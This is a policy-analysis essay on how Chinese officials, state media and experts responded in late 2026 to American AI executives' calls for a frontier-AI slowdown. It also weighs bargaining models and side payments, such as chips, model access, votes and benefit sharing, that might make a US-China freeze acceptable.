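Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied briefly on 14 September, telling reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) adds that Guo called for the open and inclusive development of AI for the good of all. In these remarks he neither accused the United States of trying to make its lead permanent nor discussed how dangerous AI was.

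Some later accounts made the official reply sound more specific. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, wrote that the ministry had dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy. Guo's published words support only the charge of fearmongering, not the alleged motive. Stan reported that the Commerce Ministry had called the essay further proof of America's pursuit of technological hegemony, but a ministry spokesperson had used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay came out.

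The Commerce Ministry was responding to American security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a normal practice, accused Washington of wanting a monopoly of computing power, and threatened countermeasures. The statement was the closest any ministry came that month to accusing Washington of lock-in, but it also offered talks based on equality and mutual benefit.

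The longer Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), reports the commerce ministry's spokesperson as saying that the United States wanted to win alone rather than let humanity win together. It also includes a remark missing from the English report, that the industry is at a critical stage when risks keep emerging. So the ministry was not talking about risk only to please foreigners.

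The *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid under the *People's Daily*, was much blunter. Its editors called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said the essay's real agenda was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The paper often expresses views that officials would phrase more carefully, but its editorials are not government policy, and the scholars it chose to quote on this subject were critics.

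Several of them made the lock-in argument directly. Liang Huaixin, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the Global Times that the demands showed a desire to preserve the American advantage and consolidate technological hegemony. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said leading companies were trying to turn a short-lived lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian, of Fudan University, expected audits and safety tests to slow small companies more than large ones. Zhang and Liu were describing what leading companies do to all their competitors, a common complaint in Silicon Valley too. A freeze that treated the two countries equally could still leave Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of smaller American companies.

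The charge of hypocrisy had two parts, one of which concerned chips. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei could not ask for Chinese cooperation while trying to cut off China's computing power, as People's Daily Online reports. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised the same problem more mildly with the Associated Press, asking what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute.

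The other part concerned Anthropic's conduct. The Global Times noted that the essay came out a day after reports that the company hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. Anthropic had also made computing deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, and had promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years. OpenAI endorsed a slowdown days after releasing a new flagship model. Anthropic's spending would make a Chinese official doubt that a slowdown was coming. It doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, because a company that wanted everyone to slow down together could still have good reason to prepare for a race in the meantime.

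Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, also saw a commercial motive, telling the newspaper that cheap open Chinese models were threatening Anthropic's business. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that companies gain policy influence and a higher valuation by describing AI as powerful and dangerous. He also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

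### "Speed up their pace"

A few days later Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, argued that Chinese companies might need to speed up until they could feel the risks of AI themselves, according to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026). He thought American developers might perceive risks that Chinese developers could not, because the Americans had far more computing power and more advanced models. He also wanted to balance development with risk management.

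Huawei sells the chips that Chinese developers would need for this, so Xu had a commercial interest in his conclusion. But Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, agreed with him that people in American laboratories may be seeing more dangerous things. If so, the two sides disagree partly because the Americans have seen evidence that the Chinese have not. American companies could reduce the disagreement by showing Chinese testers what unreleased American models have done, though this would reveal some of what the United States wants to keep secret.

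Xu's approach is a problem for anyone who wants to stop before AI becomes dangerous, because China would learn that it needed to slow down only after building models capable of causing harm. CAISI estimates that Chinese models are eight months behind American ones, so a danger that appeared in an American laboratory today would appear in a Chinese one next summer, when American models would be more advanced.

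### Brakes, frameworks and summits

Chinese officials have said more about the dangers of AI than these replies suggest. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, has called for guardrails and brakes on AI. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, also spoke of brakes at Davos in January 2025, saying that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work. Ding was describing brakes as a way to go fast safely, which supports testing and emergency controls but doesn't imply that AI development should stop.

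China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework in the week of the dispute over the essay. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that the framework covers autonomous agents, hacking by frontier models and recursive self-improvement, which were also Amodei's main concerns. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. China also has a Five-Year Plan that makes spreading AI through the economy a main strategy for growth, and local governments are offering AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies.

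ABC News reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. Translation can mislead here, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. An intelligence chief who uses it may be thinking of espionage or political unrest rather than AI that escapes control.

Some Chinese experts want more than guardrails. Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and investor, said in September that developers should put more effort into testing models and less into expanding their abilities, according to *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai Global. This is close to Amodei's position. Zhang has no government post, but the article appeared only two weeks after the *Global Times* attacked the same idea. Chinese experts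 could evidently still argue for caution in public.

In an August interview, translated as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Fudan University professor Cai Cuihong recommended that China and the United States cooperate on common methods for testing dangerous abilities, notification of serious accidents, and human control over nuclear weapons. None of these measures would require either side to open its most sensitive technology. She thought cooperation was unlikely soon on core model capability, training data, advanced chips or military uses. A freeze would need agreement on two of these, capability and chips.

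Trump and Xi kept almost exactly to her list. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed on a dialogue about AI risks as well as the incident channel. After they met again in November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions using AI. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding appears to cover more decisions, but "involved" is a looser requirement than "control".

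The AI talks expected in November produced no announced result. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who were supposed to lead the follow-up, apparently did not meet about AI in Shenzhen, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). In early December, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear. Either government could be responsible for the delay.

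### The Hong Kong forum

On 30 November Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new essays, each saying that his company had slowed down. Faisal reports that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve its security and clean up its training data. Altman said OpenAI had slowed internal development and that this had hurt its competitive position. With these steps the companies partly answered the charge that they would not do what they asked of others. But if all American frontier developers had made no progress for six weeks, an eight-month Chinese lag would have shrunk by less than a fifth.

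Senior Chinese experts replied two days later at a forum in Hong Kong that Tsinghua University helped organize. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He opposed restrictions based on "one concern or another". According to Kanchwala, Gao would allow restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

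Gao's exception could be large. In his second essay, Amodei asks for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and an AI that redesigns its successors could easily change their goals. The two men might agree on which systems to restrict but disagree on when. Gao would let development continue until a system shows, or could show, the dangerous property. A freeze would stop development earlier because its supporters don't trust anyone to recognize the property in time. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who moderated the panel, lent some support to that concern when he warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set.

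Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He considered AI an engineered system rather than an uncontrollable natural force, and recommended the example of civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with new technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise argued that the risk depends on how people build AI, but he concluded that regulation needed more time, whereas Gong concluded that it was enough.

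The comparison with aviation also allows for a halt. In March 2019 China's aviation regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, ahead of the Americans. It acted quickly, but only after two crashes had killed people. Gong wanted mandatory reporting of AI incidents and urged the two governments to agree on what counts as one.

At least in the published accounts, Gao and Gong rejected a slowdown without mentioning lock-in, whereas the replies in the *Global Times* did mention it. A deal that let China catch up first would answer Liang Huaixin's objection, but someone who thinks development should come first would still see little reason to sign it.

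### Who objected to what

| Speaker | Position | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Ministry, 9 September | Government, answering the distillation charge | American monopoly; other countries' right to share in AI |
| *Global Times* editors, 13 September | State newspaper | Containment of China |
| Guo Jiakun, 14 September | Government | Confrontation; AI should develop openly for all |
| Xiang Ligang, September | Commentator | Asking for cooperation while restricting chips |
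| Xiao Qian, September | Tsinghua scholar | Commercial self-interest |
| Liu Shaoshan, September | Robotics researcher | Companies exaggerate the danger |
| Eric Xu, September | Huawei chairman | Chinese developers can't yet see the danger |
| Liang Huaixin, September | University researcher | Lock-in of the American advantage |
| Gao Wen, December | Government adviser | Development comes first |
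| Gong Ke, December | Head of a research institute | Executives with interests should not set the pace |

In these statements, the people furthest from government made the lock-in charge most clearly. Officials preferred to talk about monopoly, confrontation and everyone's right to develop AI. They had used that language for years, so they did not invent these objections to answer Amodei. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others.

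Few Chinese critics of calls to slow AI denied the danger outright. Most doubted the remedy or the motives of the people proposing it. Liu Shaoshan thought companies were exaggerating but still took long-term risks seriously. In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognizes that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm.

### Three readings

One explanation for the replies is that China sincerely fears lock-in. This fits its denunciation of the 1963 test ban, Jiang's speech and its experience of American chip controls. In July, before the replies, the columnist Chen Xia predicted that Washington would use talks to write rules that left other countries permanently behind, Asia Times reported. The fear was justified in this case, because Amodei had said he wanted to widen the lead. But the 1996 test ban shows that Beijing can accept a limit while it is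 behind, and nobody in the Chinese government has said that it would reject every limit on AI for this reason.

The replies could also be a bargaining position. A government that expects negotiations has good reason to complain about chips first and give ground later, as China did over peaceful nuclear explosions. China also uses talks themselves as leverage, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in protest against arms sales to Taiwan. Chen Xia named access to technology and looser export controls as what China really cares about. Beijing's refusal to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips counts somewhat against this reading. If China wanted chips in return for cooperation, one would expect it to take those already on offer, although it may have been holding out for better ones.

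The remaining possibility is that China simply disagrees about the risk. Xu, Gao and Gong all gave reasons for continuing that would apply even if the two countries were level. China's heavy investment in using AI throughout its economy suggests that its leaders expect large benefits from it. The safety framework, the warnings of Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang, and the Commerce Ministry's remark about emerging risks do show that many influential people in China take the danger seriously, but not that they consider it urgent enough to justify stopping.

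The three explanations can all be true of different people, or of one government at different times. Fear of lock-in best explains the anger at Amodei's essay. Disagreement about risk seems the more serious obstacle to a freeze on equal terms, because better terms would not remove it. This judgment relies heavily on the views of a few experts who advise the government but don't make its decisions.

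### What would tell them apart

An observer can learn little from China's hostile words, because all three explanations predict them. Suppose the observer starts by thinking the explanations equally likely, and that China was 90% likely to reply angrily if it feared lock-in, 90% if it was bargaining, and 70% if it merely disagreed about the risk. After the angry reply, the observer should put 36% on fear of lock-in, 36% on bargaining and 28% on disagreement, little changed from 33% each.

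A serious offer would reveal more. Imagine that Washington proposed a common ceiling at the American level and looser chip controls, and China accepted. If acceptance was 70% likely for a government that feared lock-in, 60% for one that was bargaining and 10% for one that saw no urgent danger, the observer's confidence in disagreement would drop from 28% to about 6%. Fear of lock-in and bargaining would remain almost equally likely. (All these percentages are invented.)

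Washington could offer the equal ceiling alone to test whether China fears lock-in or is bargaining. A government that mainly feared permanent inferiority should show interest, while one that was bargaining should refuse until it was also offered chips. The test is imperfect because a fearful government might still worry about American models it had not seen.

If China became more cooperative as it caught up, that would fit both explanations for its earlier resistance. Its fear of lock-in should fade as the gap closes, and by Xu's reasoning, Chinese developers would also start to see the dangers at that point. A serious accident in a Chinese laboratory while China was still well behind would be more informative. If Beijing then slowed its own companies, that would suggest that it had resisted largely because it didn't believe in the danger.

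The incident channel already offers a smaller test of whether fear of lock-in explains China's reluctance. Reporting accidents would not fix anyone's place in the race, so that fear gives China little reason to delay. If Washington sent a team with a clear mandate and Beijing still refused to agree on definitions, bargaining over other subjects or a lack of concern would explain the refusal better than fear of lock-in.

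### Policing others

By early December 2026, no government had formally offered China a freeze, let alone joint enforcement of one. The protocol Bessent described in May concerned non-state actors. When Chinese officials commented on Amodei's essay, they did not say whether they would help stop Brazil, Japan or the United Arab Emirates from building frontier AI.

Agreeing to a freeze would also conflict with Chinese leaders' talk of equal rights to develop AI. Better terms for China would not resolve that conflict, because Beijing has promised those rights to other countries. Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI and called for a governance framework that includes developing countries.

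The nuclear record suggests that such principles can change. In August 1963 a Chinese government spokesman said that whether nuclear weapons helped peace depended on who had them, and Beijing went on criticizing the superpowers' attempts to keep other countries from getting the bomb. But in 1992, 24 years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, China joined the treaty it had once called a fraud, as one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. In 2006 it voted for United Nations sanctions on its ally North Korea for testing a nuclear weapon, though by then China had secured the status it was helping to deny to others.

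## Side payments that could offset the loss

A side payment is a benefit that one party gives another to make it accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. Recognition as a nuclear power gave China a stake in a treaty it had once called a fraud. Washington would probably have to give China a stake in an AI freeze too, and might have to offer it a side payment.

### How small a payment could work

In the earlier example, a freeze is worth 10 to the United States and 6 to China, and China refuses it at k = 2 because its utility is −2. Suppose the United States hands over an amount t of its own gain. China now gets 6 + t and the United States gets 10 − t, so the gap shrinks to 4 − 2t. By Grieco's formula, China's utility is then:

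6 + t − k(4 − 2t)

At k = 2 this simplifies to 5t − 2, so a payment of 0.4 makes China indifferent and anything more makes it willing. Such a small payment is enough because each unit adds five to China's payoff. One comes from China's own gain, and four come from narrowing the gap by two units, which China counts double.

The payment that makes China indifferent is (4k − 6) / (1 + 2k), which is about 0.86 at k = 3 and 1.62 at k = 10. As k grows, the payment approaches 2, at which point both countries get 8.

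Washington would still be better off with the deal. If it also weights gaps at k = 2, a payment of 0.4 lowers its utility from 18 to 16, compared with 0 without a deal. So if the two countries can divide the benefit freely, concern about relative gains alone can't prevent a freeze that makes them better off together, because an equal split would satisfy both at any k.

Asking China to police third parties as well would require a larger side payment. If policing cost China 1 and the United States nothing, the payment would have to rise from 0.4 to 1. If policing cost each country 1, the payment would have to rise to 0.6.

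The money, or whatever else Washington gave up, would not have to go to China. If the United States sacrificed 1 unit of its gain, China would gain 6 to America's 9 and would be indifferent at k = 2. The American offer to scrap battleships in 1921 worked partly this way. Retiring some of the strongest unreleased American AI models might work the same way, if China could verify it.

Washington could also try to lower k, since China needs no payment at k = 1.5. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that states might agree to keep their armed forces near their present size, for instance by not building huge fleets of drones. A lead in AI would then be harder to turn into military strength. But they acknowledge that AI might help with hacking or military strategy without any new hardware, and a limit on drones would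 not prevent that.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that the United States can transfer exactly the right amount, but many real benefits come in large pieces. In the example, Washington gains from the deal if it transfers less than 3.6 units. Suppose China will accept only a complete copy of the best American model, which would shift 5 units from the United States to China. China would then get 11 and the United States 5, so the deal would favor China and Washington would refuse it.

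A side payment can also shift power. In the earlier example of a commitment problem, the United States does better to race immediately if it expects China's chance of winning a race to rise by more than 25 percentage points during the first year. The freeze could survive if new Chinese factories added 20 points. But if the United States also had to send chips to persuade China to sign, and those chips added another 10 points, the total increase would be 30 and the United States would do better to race than to sign.

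The payer may also stop paying. If China sees only a one-in-four chance that Washington will deliver, a promise of 0.4 is worth 0.1 to China, and Washington has to promise 1.6 for the promise to be worth 0.4. If China puts the chance below about one in nine, Washington would have to promise more than 3.6, which is more than it would be willing to deliver, so no sincere promise could be large enough.

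### What the H200 episode says about chips

Advanced chips look like the obvious side payment. According to McGuire, Chinese officials and companies have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on their AI. At the two governments' only AI safety dialogue under President Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about the controls.

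Yet when Washington began to license Nvidia's H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases to relieve a temporary shortage of computing power for training, while still pursuing self-sufficiency. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each approved company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

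Treasury Secretary Bessent described this as a "paucity of orders", AsiaOne reported. Orders for the H200 were weak because the Chinese government held them down. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

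This choice meant giving up a lot of computing power. Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026 (Bresnick 2026, *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*). The stock in Hong Kong was four-fifths as large, and Reuters reported that Chinese alternatives could not yet match the H200's capabilities. A government that leaves so many good chips in a warehouse must value hardware much less when a rival could stop supplying it.

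Later events gave Beijing more reason for that discount. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips and remote access to them. The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25 but was no longer shipping them. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The halt may have had more to do with Beijing's import limits than with Washington. Either way, Chinese companies could not rely on future deliveries when planning data centers.

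American chips still have some value to China as a side payment. Bresnick describes China's approach as a portfolio, in which companies use American hardware for their most demanding work while the government builds up domestic suppliers. Beijing has told data center operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. It has also told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models), while it considered letting them use H200s for advanced research.

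That division makes it harder to offer China chips in exchange for a freeze. A freeze would end most frontier training, the one use for which Beijing has been willing to accept American chips in limited numbers. Inference would continue, but Beijing wants to reserve it for Chinese chips. Beijing might relax that rule, since China wants to use AI throughout its economy and doesn't have enough computing power to do so. But H200s are already on offer without a freeze, so the side payment would have to be something better, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Servers containing them sell unofficially in China for more than 20 million yuan.

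Chipmaking equipment would be worth much more to Beijing because it would help China do without American chips. It would also be the most dangerous payment from Washington's point of view. Rhodium Group classes the equipment controls as "foundational", meaning that they are meant to hold back Chinese chip production, rather than "transactional", its term for controls that Washington has imposed and lifted as part of bargaining. The Dutch and Japanese governments would also have to agree, because their companies make many of the machines.

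Washington has already used chips as something like a side payment. It blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested that the reversal was a concession in return for Chinese rare earth magnets, but Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such exchange. If American officials can't agree on what they traded, Chinese officials may not know what they would lose by breaking the deal.

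### The other things Washington could offer

| Payment | Value to China | Effect on power | Can the payer take it back? | Who would have to deliver it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced chips | High for companies, lower for the government | More Chinese compute | It can stop deliveries but not easily recover chips | US government, Nvidia, TSMC |
| Chipmaking equipment | Very high | Large and lasting | Machines stay but need foreign parts and service | US, Dutch and Japanese governments |
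| A ceiling China may rise to | High if China fears lock-in | Ends the American lead in models | Only by breaking the freeze | Both governments |
| Access to models on American servers | Modest | Small | At once | American companies |
| Copies of frontier models | High | Large | Not without special chips | American companies and government |
| A share of AI revenue | Small beside China's economy | Small | Every year | Congress and the companies |
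| Joint safety research | Depends on how dangerous China thinks AI is | Small, if it reveals little about capability | Not once shared | Laboratories in both countries |
| Equal votes | High | A Chinese veto over the rules | Only by leaving | Both governments |
| Trade concessions | Moderate | Small in AI | Within days | Mostly the president |

The ratings are judgments and depend on the details. A ceiling that China may rise to has some unusual advantages. Negotiators could divide the benefit finely, because they could set the ceiling at the American level or a few months below it. China would gain the benefit through its own work, and Washington could not stop it without disputing the test results or openly breaking the freeze. The ceiling would also directly address the lock-in objection, but the United States would give up its lead and much of its response window.

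Equal votes would cost no money and could take effect on the first day, but their value to China depends on who else gets a vote. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council grow to include other states with significant power over AI. If the council kept acting by consensus, new members could not outvote China, but each would have its own veto, which would make China's less special. Beijing would probably ask for a say over admissions before it counted the seat as a side payment.

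The chip locks that Aarne and Petrie describe would make such a vote hard to take away, because the chips would reject any new rule without enough members' cryptographic signatures. A country that made its own chips could still leave gradually by building unrestricted ones, but the others would have time to respond. To address fears of hidden weaknesses, each chip could carry two security processors, one made by each side, and lock itself if the processors disagreed. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20, so a shared design might also make American chips more acceptable in Beijing.

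The United States could give China access to frontier models through American servers or by handing over a copy of the weights. If Chinese users reached a model through American servers, the provider could read their requests and cut them off immediately, so no Chinese ministry would rely on it for sensitive work. A copy of the weights would be far more valuable, but Washington could never be sure of getting it back, and Chinese developers could study it to build a better model.

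Aarne and Petrie propose a middle option, in which the United States could load a model onto secure chips in China. The chips would prevent anyone from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards. Chinese users could run the model privately, and Washington could not withdraw it. Chips that both governments would trust for this do not yet exist.

The value of sharing a model also depends on its age. In one of Scher and Thiergart's verification scenarios, an American AI can do almost any remote job, and China threatens war to stop the United States from building something stronger. The two countries agree that China may verify a slowdown of American AI, and China might also get the previous generation of models or a direct share of American economic growth. Outside such a scenario, the previous generation would be a poor offer, because China is only about eight months behind the best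 public models and would gain little that it could not build itself. Unreleased models would be worth much more, but American companies would be most reluctant to share those.

Tariff cuts would be easier to arrange. In November 2026 the United States and China were discussing reductions on about $30 billion of nonstrategic imports from each other, AsiaOne reported. A ten-point cut on that amount would save importers $3 billion a year, and Chinese exporters would get only part of the benefit. The United States could offer more, but in April 2025 it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% within days. China has little reason to accept a lasting limit on its AI in exchange for a concession that a president can withdraw so quickly.

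### Sharing the benefits of AI

Research on sharing AI's benefits between countries has mostly considered poorer countries. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) divide what a country could share into the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They also write that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might share some benefits with rivals to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe, but expect this to be politically harder than sharing with friends.

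Citing theoretical work on AI races, they also warn that sharing technology can intensify a race by giving the trailing country a better chance of winning. This objection applies directly to chips and models. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose winning is worth 100 to China and competing costs it 20. With a 15% chance of winning, China would stay out, because its average gain of 15 would be less than the cost. American technology that raised the chance to 25% would make competing worthwhile. This matters less under a freeze that both sides can verify, but China would still have the technology if the freeze collapsed.

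Money avoids most of that danger. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may value cash more than goods of the same price, because they can spend it on anything. Under one proposal they discuss, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world economy. Companies would sign before they had any such profits, when the promise would cost them little. Under another proposal, a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad.

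China already has the world's second-largest economy, so a payment of $50 billion a year, though enormous by the standards of foreign aid, would be only about a quarter of one percent of its output. American voters would be unlikely to approve it. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, and that aid went mostly to poor countries, not to a military rival. Shares in American companies would be no safer for China than annual payments. China would know that the shares could be frozen, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

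A promise to share the gains from winning an AI race has a similar weakness. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever built superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The argument is that a country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources than a 20% chance of all of it.

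Grieco's formula alone gives no reason for that preference, since a country's average share and its average gap with its rival are the same either way. The preference makes sense if each additional percentage point is worth less than the last. For example, if value grows with the square root of a country's share, a guaranteed 20% share is worth 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. But the promise would be least reliable when it came due because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recognizes, the winner would no longer have an incentive to share.

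Joint safety research is easier to sustain because both countries benefit from it. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the United States sharing data on objects in orbit, even with China, to prevent satellite collisions. In Gan's model of a pause, matched safety research extended cooperation from 18.9 to 25.5 months. However, joint research is inefficient as compensation because helping both sides equally leaves the gap at 4. At k = 2, the research would have to be worth 2 to each country to have the same effect as a transfer of 0.4.

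Sharing might work better on third parties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal for an international body that would certify countries that met common safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both joined, others would have a powerful reason to follow. Part of what third parties received would then come from Chinese companies, and Washington should count this as a cost to China when it works out what China needs in return.

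### What earlier bargains cost and achieved

Dennis and colleagues mention Atoms for Peace as a possible model for AI. President Eisenhower launched it in 1953 to spread civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. From 1955 the United States offered friendly countries up to $350,000 each toward a research reactor. The NPT later made civilian help part of the bargain with nonnuclear-weapon states. In recent years the IAEA's fund for technical assistance has had a target of around €90 million a year. Those sums are small for so large a treaty, but most members had no bomb program to give up, so it is hard to tell how many the assistance persuaded.

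A side payment to India shifted power. Canada supplied a research reactor that began operating in 1960, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but used plutonium from it in a 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor and the knowledge. Chips given to China for running hospitals and factories could likewise be used to train models if the freeze broke down.

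In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to a nuclear freeze in exchange for energy aid. It would stop operating its plutonium-producing reactor, stop building two larger ones, and admit inspectors. In return, an international consortium would build it two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, with South Korea and Japan paying most of the estimated $4.6 billion cost. The United States would arrange 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of these reactors was ready.

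The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, and North Korea never finished its larger reactors. But both sides had reasons to complain. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing, oil often arrived late, and workers poured the first concrete for the consortium's reactors only in August 2002. North Korea, meanwhile, secretly pursued uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. When the United States confronted North Korea that October, the consortium stopped the oil and North Korea expelled the inspectors. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The consortium gave up on its reactors that year, after spending about $1.5 billion on them. The United States had contributed around $400 million, mostly for oil.

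Supporters can say that a few hundred million American dollars bought an eight-year halt, while critics can say that North Korea took the oil and prepared to cheat. Both are right, and they would disagree in the same way about an AI freeze that lasted eight years and then failed. The episode also shows why it is hard to punish a violation by stopping payment. Washington could threaten to cut off the oil, but once the consortium stopped sending it, North Korea had less reason to keep the part of the deal it was still observing.

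The most successful precedent involved China. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India stayed out at first because they were just beginning to supply refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people and did not want to pay more for substitutes that Western companies controlled. In 1990 the members created a fund with $160 million for its first three years and set aside up to $80 million more in case the two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

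The fund pays the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals, and donors have given it more than $4 billion. A committee of seven rich and seven developing countries runs it, and neither group can pass a decision without the other. The protocol also gave developing countries ten more years to comply, during which their use could rise to 0.3 kilograms per person. China therefore received money, equal votes and room to increase its use. China ended most production of the main chemicals in 2007, more than two years early. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was making one of them again, and later measurements traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted.

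Refrigerants gave nobody a military advantage, though, and the American company DuPont was ready to sell substitutes. The United States could help China switch without making it a more dangerous rival, so k was probably close to zero. The protocol is good evidence that China responds to a well-designed package when its main objection is cost, but much weaker evidence of what China would want in return for giving up a chance at strategic equality.

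### The case for pressure instead

McGuire thinks Washington should not offer China side payments. Writing before the May 2026 summit, he rejected looser export controls because China might catch up and then use its AI against the United States. He also rejected waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to change Chinese priorities. He recommended narrow safety talks with "maximum pressure" on chips, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons.

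McGuire expects China to bargain only when it no longer thinks it can catch up. If China were eighteen or twenty-four months behind, he argues, it would see existing American AI as a profound threat and welcome even modest limits on it. He also expects China to comply, because it would fear that superior American models would help Washington catch any cheating. Anthropic supports tighter controls for a related reason. According to the news site Domino Theory, a May 2026 company memo warns that a close race would push companies on both sides to release products before testing them properly and make governments slower to regulate.

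In Grieco's terms, a side payment makes the deal better for China, while pressure makes having no deal worse. In the earlier example, a race left China 3 worse off and the United States 2 better off, and China valued that outcome at −13. If tighter controls left China 5 worse off and the United States 4 better off, China would value the race at −23, and the original freeze, at −2, would look much better by comparison.

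But the same pressure could make the United States lose interest in a freeze, because it would now value the race at 22 and the freeze at 18. China would have to pay the United States a transfer of at least 0.8 to stop. McGuire accepts that China would have little leverage in such talks, but he says less about why an American government that was clearly winning would agree to limit itself.

Pressure would also take time to widen China's lag, which can't grow by more than one month per month even if Chinese developers stop improving. Going from eight months to eighteen would take at least ten months, and going to twenty-four would take at least sixteen. If Chinese developers kept improving at half the American rate, those times would double to twenty and thirty-two months. Anyone who wants a freeze because AI is quickly becoming dangerous would have to accept that much more racing first.

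Other specialists think pressure would be counterproductive. Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who argued that treating Chinese progress as theft would make technical safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations called the export controls "an act of aggression" and said Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. He also argued that the controls had not stopped China from building powerful AI, so the United States would give up less than it thought by loosening them.

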